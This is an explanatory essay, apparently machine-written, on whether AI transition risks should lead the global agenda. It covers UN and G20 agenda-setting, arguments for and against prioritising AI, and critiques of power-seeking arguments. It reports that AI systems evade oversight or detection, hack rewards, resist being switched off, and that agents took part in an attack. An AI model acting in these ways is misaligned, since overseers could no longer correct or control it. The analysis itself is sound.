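# Should policymakers put the risks of the AI transition at the centre of the global agenda, or treat them as one issue among many?

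## What it means to put an issue at the centre of the global agenda

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems match and then exceed people at most intellectual work, along with the upheaval this causes. Policymakers disagree about how much attention its dangers deserve. Some would put them at the top of the problems that heads of government handle in person. Others would rank them beside nuclear war and pandemics, or leave them to the bodies that already deal with health, labour and arms. Some would keep AI away from international bodies altogether. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about diplomacy, because governments and international bodies can handle only a few problems seriously at once.

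### The transition and its risks

Definitions of the start of the AI transition vary. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, defines early "artificial general intelligence" as systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, a looser test than "most intellectual work". People who agree on what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) can do can therefore still disagree on whether the transition has begun.

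The term "AI transition risks" covers four main large-scale dangers of the period. Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. For example, a company might let a system run its computer network, and the system might copy itself to outside machines before the engineers could stop it. As an example of catastrophic misuse, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, described people using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, in an email quoted in Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Extreme concentration of power could occur if a ruler replaced soldiers, police and officials with AI systems and so no longer needed anyone's obedience. Severe economic disruption would follow if AI systems took over most office work within a few years and tens of millions of people lost their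 wages before governments had found another way to support them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity survives. An engineered plague that killed a tenth of the population would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover. Diplomats use "existential" more loosely. In September 2026 the United Nations scheduled a leaders' meeting on the "existential threats" of sea level rise, which endangers the survival of some states but not of the species. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures, whether or not the threat is real.

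### Who decides what is on the agenda

The global agenda is the set of problems to which heads of government and international bodies give sustained time, staff and money. Several forums set it, each with its own rule for who may put a problem forward, and nobody keeps a single list.

The agenda of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, is the easiest to get an issue onto. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Documents relating to agendas of principal organs*, member states, other UN organs and the Secretary-General can all add items to the provisional agenda, which the UN Secretariat must issue 60 days before a session opens. States that miss that date can request a supplementary item until 30 days before the opening, and an additional item after that, even during the session. Each request needs an explanatory memorandum. The General Committee, a steering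 group, then recommends which items to adopt and which committee should take each one, and the Assembly decides.

The global agenda is long because it is easy to add issues to it. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda of the eightieth regular session of the General Assembly* (2025) has 174 items. It names AI once, in a sub-item on military AI that is the last of 39 under "General and complete disarmament". Road safety, sport and a code of ethics for tourism each have their own item. These titles understate the Assembly's interest in AI, though. In 2025 it also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose mandate is strictly scientific and non-political, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026). A small state can also get a text on AI adopted. According to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the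 Resolution* (2026), on 31 August 2026 the Assembly adopted Tajikistan's proposal for a yearly International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, although a commemorative day requires very little of anyone.

It is harder to get an issue onto the agenda at leaders' level. Around the general debate of September 2026, when heads of state and government speak, the United Nations scheduled high-level meetings on the right to development, climate action, sea level rise, pandemics, racism and the elimination of nuclear weapons, but none on AI.

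The Security Council has 15 members, and its decisions can bind every UN member state. Under United Nations rules from 1946, the Secretary-General draws up the provisional agenda for each meeting and the Council's president approves it. The rules admit only certain kinds of business, such as communications from states, but according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, the Council no longer keeps to those categories. The presidency rotates monthly, so each member gets a chance to choose a theme. South Korea used its turn in September 2025 for a debate on AI, which South Korea's president chaired. The debate was the country's signature event of the month and was held under the general item "Maintenance of international peace and security", according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI got an afternoon of high-level attention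 but no agenda item of its own, and the next Council president was free to choose another theme. Even when an issue has its own item, the Council drops it after three years without consideration, unless a member state asks to keep it.

In the G7 (seven rich democracies) and the G20 (the largest economies), the presidency moves to a new country each year and the host largely sets the programme. The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026 and will host the leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December. It cut 16 working groups to four, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, and dropped the climate finance targets and inequality plans that were prominent under Brazil and South Africa. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the group had become "basically the G100", as TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* reported. One host can therefore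 remove in a year what several earlier hosts built up. AI stayed on the agenda as a technology to promote, and the three themes listed in Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* are lighter regulation, secure and affordable energy, and innovation. Putting AI on the agenda is therefore different from putting its risks there, and a count of meetings "on AI" would wrongly record the Miami summit as a success for people worried about those risks.

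Treaty conferences, where the parties to a treaty meet to carry it out and extend it, are steadier. Climate change has one almost every year, whoever is in office. But a conference can take up only what its treaty covers, which excludes problems that have no treaty. The remaining option is a summit on a single subject, which any government can call if enough others agree to come. Britain held one on AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, and other countries have since hosted successors.

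### How full the agenda is

Agenda capacity is the limit on how many problems an institution can handle seriously at once. In 2025, Guterres's staff tried to measure the load on the UN as part of a reform programme called UN80. They counted mandates, which are instructions from member states to UN staff, usually given in resolutions. The figures below come from the UN's *Mandate implementation review* (2025).

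| What the UN's staff counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946 | more than 40,000 |
| Mandate documents that the Secretariat's entities cite in current budgets | nearly 4,000 |
| Committees and other bodies that need Secretariat support (2025) | more than 240 |
| Meetings (2024) | 27,000 |
| Secretariat reports (2024) | more than 1,100 |
| Direct cost of meetings and reports (2024) | more than $360 million, over 10% of the regular budget |
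| Subjects of Assembly resolutions in 1990 that were still subjects of resolutions in 2024 | more than 30% |

Press accounts misreported some of these figures. UN News' *A mandate for change* reported more than 40,000 "active mandates" and around 400 bodies. The first number is the total of all texts since 1946. The review counted about a tenth as many active mandates, but it included only those that Secretariat entities cite in their budgets, so the number across the whole UN system may well be higher. Guterres gave the correct number of bodies, 240, when he briefed member states, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Presents More-Focused, Digital-Driven ‘Life-Cycle’ Approach to Improve UN Mandate Implementation*.

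The 30 per cent figure also needs care, because the review's staff counted the subjects of resolutions rather than agenda items. Jordan Ryan, a former UN Assistant Secretary-General, reworded it in the Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* as the share of 1990 topics "still on the agenda" in 2024, but an item can be on the agenda without producing a resolution. About a fifth of the items that come up every year led to no resolution or decision in 2024. The other 70 per cent of 1990's subjects have not necessarily gone, either. The Assembly regularly discusses 371 items and sub-items, of which 215 return every year and the rest at longer intervals, so some of the missing subjects were probably just not due in 2024.

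An item that stays on the agenda for decades is not necessarily a waste, since some problems remain unsolved, as nuclear disarmament has since 1990. Other findings in the review are stronger evidence of inertia. More than 85 per cent of active mandates lack any instruction on when to review or end them, and more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 closely repeat an earlier text. Member states can still change the system. Over about a decade they created more than 60 bodies and closed more than 50, so new bodies do get added and the total grows slowly.

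UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026) reports that the Assembly voted by 168 to 4 on 31 March 2026 to start reviewing the backlog of existing mandates. A formal working group open to all member states will carry out the review, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). If the group retires many mandates, a new subject such as AI will face less competition. But the previous attempt, in 2006, failed, and the problems have since grown worse, according to the review itself.

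### Four things that run short

"Attention" covers several resources that run out at different rates. Leaders' time is the hardest to expand, because no reform can add days to their year. The UN general debate in September 2026 took six days, and the G20 summit in Miami will take two.

Negotiators' time is also scarce. Bruno Ríos, a diplomat with over ten years of experience at the UN, writes in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN80* that negotiators handle close to 300 resolutions in the Assembly's main session, plus a dozen or so separate negotiations. The burden falls hardest on small missions, where the same few people cover everything. Ríos attributes the failure of earlier reforms partly to exhaustion. After 2006, delegates spent two years on a database of mandates and gave up. The UN80 review was meant to free up negotiators' time, but when it began, the Group of 77,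 the main coalition of developing countries, objected that it would clash with the busiest months of the session.

The regular budget makes up only about 5 per cent of the UN system's resources, so the direct cost of the meetings and reports comes to roughly half a per cent of the total. Acting on what the meetings decide is more expensive, and a new subject may get no new money for it. According to the United Nations review, more than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions in 2024 ordered new activities "within existing resources", a phrase over four times as common as in 2000. Staff who take on an AI task on those terms must drop or cut back other work. This is crowding out, in which one problem loses attention or money because another gains it. Most UN money, however, cannot easily be moved. Voluntary contributions supply about 80 per cent of the system's funds, and donors tie more than 85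 per cent of those contributions to purposes they choose. An agenda decision in New York therefore cannot redirect some two thirds of the system's funds unless the donors change their minds.

Political credit, the last of the four, is the stock of favours and concessions that a government can use to win agreement from others. The Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, so in practice everyone must go along. Ríos writes that delegates use points in one text to bargain over another. A government that insists on strict AI rules may have to give way on debt or trade.

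Different proposals need different mixes of these resources. A scientific panel needs some money and researchers' time, but very little attention from heads of state. A treaty on frontier AI would take years of negotiators' work and a great deal of political capital, especially from the countries where the leading companies are based. Saying that AI "deserves more attention" doesn't specify which of these resources should be committed, or by whom.

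### Five possible answers

Positions on where the risks of the AI transition belong fall along a scale.

1. AI first. The risks become the central item: a problem with a standing place at leaders' level, its own process and first call on political effort. When AI and another problem compete for a summit or a concession, AI wins.
2. AI on a short list. The risks get the same standing as a handful of other top dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and none of these has an automatic claim over the rest.
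3. AI as one issue among many. It has its own line on the programme, next to dozens of others. The president of the Assembly's 2026 session took roughly this view. Of the six priorities listed in Global Issues' *‘This is not 1945’* (2026), the fifth groups AI with digital governance and "safeguarding the next generation".
4. AI mainstreamed. Mainstreaming means handling a problem inside bodies that already exist for other purposes. Disarmament diplomats take military AI, health officials take medical AI, and nobody runs a process for the transition as a whole.
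5. AI off the global agenda. National governments, or small groups of them, deal with the risks as they see fit.

Washington has come closest to the last answer. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* reports that at the Security Council debate of September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". This position rules out global control of AI but not international discussion of it, as the G20 programme shows. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes Council members as divided over whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks.

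A government can stand on different steps in different forums. It might want AI to come first at the G7, where most members are close allies, and to be mainstreamed at the UN. The steps are also not equally far apart. Moving from one issue among many to the short list is probably the largest jump, because leaders then start to spend time on AI every year.

The best-known call to put AI risk high on the global agenda is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed.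 In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might open up discussion.

The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk calls reducing that risk "a global priority" "alongside" other risks "such as" pandemics and nuclear war. This wording places AI on a short list of priorities, although campaigners and critics sometimes treat it as a call to put AI above everything else. The words "such as" leave the list open, so it could include climate change, which the statement does not name. The statement concerns only extinction and gives no direct support to concerns about mass unemployment or an AI-backed dictatorship. Because it contains no probability, date or policy, people with very different views of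 the danger could all sign it. Their signatures are good evidence that prominent experts took the risk seriously in 2023, but weak evidence of how large the risk is and no evidence of whether the UN or the G7 could reduce it.

### Total importance and marginal value

Two people can agree on how bad every danger is and still rank them differently, because "priority" has two meanings. One is total importance, the amount of harm that a problem threatens. The other is marginal value, the good that the next unit of effort does. As a rough formula,

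marginal value = expected harm × share of that harm which the next unit of effort removes,

where expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The second factor depends on tractability, which is how much a given effort reduces a problem.

Suppose one problem accounts for a million expected deaths and already has thousands of diplomats working on it, while another accounts for 200,000 and has hardly any. Another year of talks would cut the harm from the first by 0.01 per cent, preventing 100 deaths, and the harm from the second by 0.5 per cent, preventing 1,000. The extra year would therefore do ten times as much good on the second problem, even though the first is five times as important.

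AI's place on the agenda could depend on whether issues are ranked by total importance or by how much additional effort would achieve. AI might be the most important issue overall and still be a poor use of a summit, if nothing that leaders could sign would change what the companies build. It might also matter less overall than nuclear war but be a better use of additional effort, because fewer officials have worked on it and the easy steps have not been taken. In the press release for the 2023 statement, Hendrycks pointed to the world's success in cooperating against nuclear risk and called for the "same level of effort" on AI. His conclusion depends both on a comparison of the dangers and on the assumption that effort on AI would reduce risk by a similar amount.

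The formula assumes that governments can add effort in small amounts, each with its own small return, but diplomacy often produces results only after a lot of effort. If the leading AI powers would sign a treaty only after three summits, the first two would achieve nothing by themselves, and a planner who valued each summit separately would never hold the first. The case for making AI a central item therefore usually rests on the value of a large, sustained effort, which governments cannot test by holding one more meeting or adding one more paragraph to a resolution.

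## The case for putting AI first

The case for giving AI first place on the global agenda has six premises, though different authors lean on different ones.

1. The AI transition puts human survival at risk, and it may settle who holds power for a very long time.
2. Time is short, because the most dangerous systems could arrive within years.
3. Some of the bad outcomes are permanent.
4. Governments and international bodies move slowly, so they have to start long before the danger arrives.
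5. The problem receives much less effort than its size warrants.
6. The way the transition goes will make every other problem easier or harder to solve.

### What first place requires

Several of these premises are just as true of dangers already on the short list. A nuclear war could kill billions of people, would be irreversible, and could start today. The claims about survival and permanence therefore justify ranking AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, but not above them.

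Slow institutions are a problem for every issue. Many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams, according to an essay from the Stimson Center. If so, diplomats have reason to start early on AI. But even with AI at the top of the UN's agenda, a treaty might come too late, and a smaller, quicker forum might do better.

The shortage of time is a stronger argument for putting AI first. A government that neglects nuclear war this year accepts an extra year of risk but can return to the problem next year. If the chance to shape the AI transition closes within a few years, a government that waits may lose it. That is a reason to deal with AI before other problems, but it doesn't show that AI matters more, and it would no longer apply if there turned out to be more time. The neglect of AI also justifies putting it first only temporarily, because after several years as the top priority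 it would no longer be neglected.

The premise that best distinguishes AI from other risks is its effect on every other problem. Nuclear war would transform other problems too, but preventing one leaves malaria and climate change as they were. A successful AI transition could bring new medicines and cheap energy. This only partly supports putting AI first, though, because other problems do harm in the meantime. A cure in 2035 won't help a child who dies of malaria next year, and much of the carbon dioxide that countries emit while they wait will stay in the air for centuries.

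The list also lacks a premise that the conclusion needs, namely that attention from leaders would reduce the danger.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at Forethought, give the most detailed defence of the claim that AI will change every other problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

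Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Up to early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, companies could run about 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year as the year before (10 × 2.5).

This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small share of the research. Once AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner, total research effort starts to grow roughly as fast as AI research effort. It grows fivefold a year even in their conservative scenario, which assumes that by then developers can't make training runs any larger and that AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement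 in its own software.

Progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort, so they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, allows for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers working at once achieve only about thirty times as much. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. With these values, achieving a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to rise roughly 600-fold over the decade.

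| | Research effort each year | Research effort over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers alone | × 1.04 | × 1.5 |
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | × 2 | × 600 |
| Conservative AI scenario | × 5 | × 10 million |
| Aggressive AI scenario | × 25 | × 100 trillion |

Even the conservative scenario yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress. The argument is weakest on physical work, because drug trials in people take years however clever the scientists are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computational biology could still advance quickly, that simulations can replace some experiments, and that AI could plan the remaining experiments far better.

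In a footnote, though, they try another formula, in which extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do until the current experiments finish. The ten-million-fold rise in effort then lifts technological growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, only a little above the 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" if ideas also get harder to find. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on how much of science has to wait for physical experiments. But governments would still find it very hard to cope with forty years of progress in ten.

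To show why, they imagine the last century's technology and events arriving ten times as fast, while human thought, elections and committee timetables keep their usual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

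### The grand challenges, and why not all of them can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems of such a decade "grand challenges". They define a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate extinction and a civilisation that does everything right. Their list includes a takeover by AI systems, engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, dictators with automated armies, regimes that lock in their values permanently, claims to resources in space, and the rights of AI systems that may have feelings.

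Many of these questions are not about how to build AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. In a summary for Forethought's newsletter, the two researchers warn against being "a single-issue voter on AI". A head of government who followed their advice would put the whole transition first, including space law and missile defence. Such a broad priority would be hard to manage, because almost every ministry could claim a part of it, and in practice it might look much like mainstreaming.

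Some people who expect very capable AI think the only challenge that matters is alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want. They argue that humanity will lose control if alignment fails, and that aligned systems can solve everything else if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For instance, chemists who search for drugs by hand today will add little if AI transforms drug discovery within a few years.

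They reject it for challenges that arrive early. A group of officials or executives could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and later, more capable systems would then work for them. They also reject it for challenges that take a long time to prepare for, since treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve fixed terms.

Their other reason is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever gets ahead will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting wealth and power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has an incentive to share. No technical agency could strike such a deal, so this is probably the paper's best argument for using leaders' own time. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it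 would be very hard to make the promises credible. The moment may also be passing already, because a president who expects to win has less reason to share. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

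The paper also argues that even people who doubt the explosion will happen should support preparing for it, because much of the preparation would sacrifice little if it never came and, like home insurance, has to be arranged before the danger arrives. Examples include training civil servants to use AI and agreeing in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This insurance argument supports such preparations better than it supports putting AI first on the global agenda, which would sacrifice much more by taking leaders' time from other problems whether or not the explosion comes.

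### Future generations

Someone who values only the next few decades can still use the definition of a grand challenge. But an older and more famous argument depends on caring about the distant future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole.

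He takes a thought experiment from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

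Bostrom then estimates the loss. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, some 10^16 people could still live on it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. He regards this as the most conservative estimate because it leaves out settlement of other planets.

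Bostrom states openly that the result assumes that value adds up across lives, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not that person already exists. If a government counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the same tiny cut in risk saves 80 of them in expectation, too few to justify a major international effort. Lowering the chance of extinction by a full percentage point would save 80 million in expectation. The argument therefore depends on counting future generations when the probability is minute or governments can barely change it. If the risk is a few per cent and governments could remove a good part of it, concern for living citizens is enough to justify acting.

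Bostrom also argues that a calculation showing the risk to be negligible may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but one such analysis in a hundred has a serious flaw, and in those cases the real chance is one in ten. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. This is a fair warning against false precision, but it applies to any speculative danger, so it gives no reason to single out AI.

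Bostrom's argument puts existential risks as a group above other problems, but it does not rank AI above the other risks he names, such as advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. It also does not support stopping AI for good, because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He describes his rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb without absolute validity.

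### The request for a special session

In 2025 a panel of experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI) made a case of this kind to the UN. The Council of Presidents, a body of former presidents of the General Assembly, had decided at a 2024 meeting in Seoul to convene the panel. Jerome Glenn chaired it, and the other eight members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Lan Xue of China.

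The panel's main reason was about timing. AGI might arrive before 2030, and governments would need years to set up rules for it, so they had to begin at once. David Wood's blog dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, quotes the six outcomes that the panel wanted to prevent:

- an irreversible loss of human oversight
- new weapons of mass destruction
- cyberattacks on power grids and other vital systems
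- extreme concentration of power, with instability between states
- existential risk
- the loss of great benefits, such as cures for cancer

It asked for a General Assembly session on AGI alone. The session would consider an observatory to give states early warning, a certification system for secure AGI, a framework convention with red lines, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

The panel's members know the subject well, but the Seoul mandate required them to stress its urgency, so their sense of urgency is not an independent finding. Their request also stops short of putting AI first, since a special session would give AI the Assembly's attention once and wouldn't lower the priority of any other problem.

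Even the push for a UN special session has been slow. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states, so former General Assembly presidents can only recommend one. The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). A year later Glenn, who runs The Millennium Project, still listed a request by member states for a session as a point for discussion.

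In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn bases his case for urgency on the Cold War. Shared fear of a runaway nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it, and he thinks fear of an AGI race should do the same. But the first major arms control treaty, the partial test ban of 1963, came after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, whereas supporters of putting AI first want governments to agree before any comparable shock.

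The UN's own scientific panel on AI, which has a wider membership, has been more reserved. In Glenn's slides of May 2026, the panel's co-chair, Bengio, reports that its members worry much more about current harms, inequality and concentration of power. He also describes pushback against more hypothetical dangers, and expected the panel to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that could plausibly follow. The Council of Presidents created its panel to study AGI, so that panel was always more likely to put AGI first.

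### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026 France convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Bengio told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent" and that none of them could contain the threat alone. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and said that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents, and for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

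Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the strongest claim for AI's priority, calling its governance "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Most newspapers carried his milder warning that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it poorly. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for dangerous models and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

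Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we could lose control of the future to AI", but also cautioned against "doomerism" and promised a "middle path". He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and for secure channels for governments and companies to share warnings. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

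Of the three, only Amodei clearly ranked AI above other security problems. Most of their requests would also not displace other issues on the agenda. Once governments have agreed on standards for testing and incident reporting, technical agencies can apply them, much as aviation authorities investigate crashes. The exception is verification between rival powers, which would probably require national leaders to be involved because it means letting foreigners inspect a country's most valuable laboratories.

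### Whether company heads can be believed

Amodei and Altman sell the technology they warn about, and alarm can be good for business. It makes the product seem extraordinarily powerful, and it can lead to strict testing rules, which burden small rivals more than large firms. Listeners have good reason to discount their warnings, but how much depends on whether people with no stake, or a different one, say the same.

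Bengio, an academic, gave much the same warning but also attacked the companies. He urged governments to reject their excuse that competition leaves them no choice, because they chose to race, Yeni Şafak reports. The third executive who spoke, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, instead criticised fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. He called for more open-source AI, on which his company's business depends. Bengio says that on the UN's scientific panel, members with industry ties were among those who resisted the more hypothetical dangers. People in the industry therefore have commercial reasons both to raise the alarm and to play it down, so commercial interest alone can't explain the alarm.

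Events are better evidence than speeches. Delangue told the Council that autonomous AI agents from OpenAI were involved in an attack on his company in July. OpenAI does not appear to have gained anything from it. The attack shows that a leading developer can fail to contain its existing systems, though it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but such promises are weak evidence until a company gives up sales to keep them.

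Another worry is that there are fewer separate voices than it seems. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, sat on the Council of Presidents' panel, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and briefed the Security Council. His judgement deserves weight, but all four reflect the judgement of the same person.

### Neglect and the climate comparison

Comparing AI with climate change is one way to test the claim that AI is neglected. Governments set up a scientific panel on climate in 1988 and agreed on a framework convention in 1992. The parties have met almost every year since 1995, adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and have a dedicated fund.

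The UN's machinery for AI is much weaker. The 40 experts on its scientific panel have no regulatory role, according to UN News (2026). The resolution that created the panel also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet alongside a telecommunications summit in Geneva in 2026 and a science and technology forum in New York in 2027, according to the timetable in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Leaders may do more, at least for a year, as Britain says it will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports.

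Weak international institutions for AI are a sign of neglect only if the danger is large enough to warrant more effort. Few international bodies deal with asteroids either, but Bostrom considers it extremely unlikely that natural events such as asteroid impacts will cause extinction within a century, so a modest effort may be about right. Neglect depends on effort relative to expected harm. If climate change received a hundred times as much effort as AI, AI would be the more neglected of the two as long as its expected harm was more than a hundredth as great. AI can therefore be more neglected without being the larger danger, but showing this still requires an estimate of the risk, and it would justify more work on AI, not necessarily putting AI first. A count of UN bodies also leaves out national AI safety institutes and the summits that began at Bletchley Park, so it makes AI look more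 neglected than it is.

The comparison is also between a new process and an old one. The climate convention came four years after the climate panel, and the Paris Agreement took another 23. The UN created its AI panel only in 2025, so at the same pace a framework convention would come around 2029 and a counterpart to Paris around 2052. AI governance is behind only if the transition will happen too soon for that timetable.

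## The case that AI's risks are too uncertain or too gradual to come first

Critics of putting AI first often conflate two arguments. One is that nobody has given good grounds for expecting a catastrophe. The other is that AI will change the world, but only as fast as hospitals, courts and ministries can adapt. A person can accept either argument without the other, and they support different policies. Doubting a catastrophe is a reason to move effort from AI to malaria or climate change, while expecting a slow transformation is a reason to work on different AI problems, and perhaps to work harder on them.

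### Would AI systems seek power?

A common reason for expecting loss of control is that AI systems will want power whatever their goals are, because power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown this in a form strong enough to matter. He works from a version by Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

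1. Companies will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, at a price they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
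6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad's target is the support that people offer for premises 3 and 4. It comes from "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means. He finds three claims hiding under that name:

- Power would help a wide range of agents to reach their goals.
- A wide range of agents will in fact pursue power.
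- A wide range of agents will pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An AI system could likewise find power useful and still refuse to take it at humanity's expense.

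People who defend the catastrophic claim usually point to failures in training. Developers reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system finds a way to earn the reward without doing what they want. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to seek keys for their own sake and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful.

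Thorstad accepts that advanced systems will have some faults of this kind. But a system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, and it would not need international attention. The argument requires systems that care very little whether they disempower humanity, and he thinks no known example comes close. Many of the examples involve very simple programs, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

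### A theorem about keeping options open

Since the informal arguments left many sceptics unmoved, some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Most of them build on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the expected value of [V*(s) − R(s)]

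Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The expectation covers all the rewards the states might carry, so power is the agent's average ability to do well later across those possible rewards.

Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in either of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Switching off is best in two of them and entering the room is best in four. With 99 places in the room, switching off would be best in only one case in a hundred. They conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, and conjecture that they would also gather resources at everyone else's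 expense.

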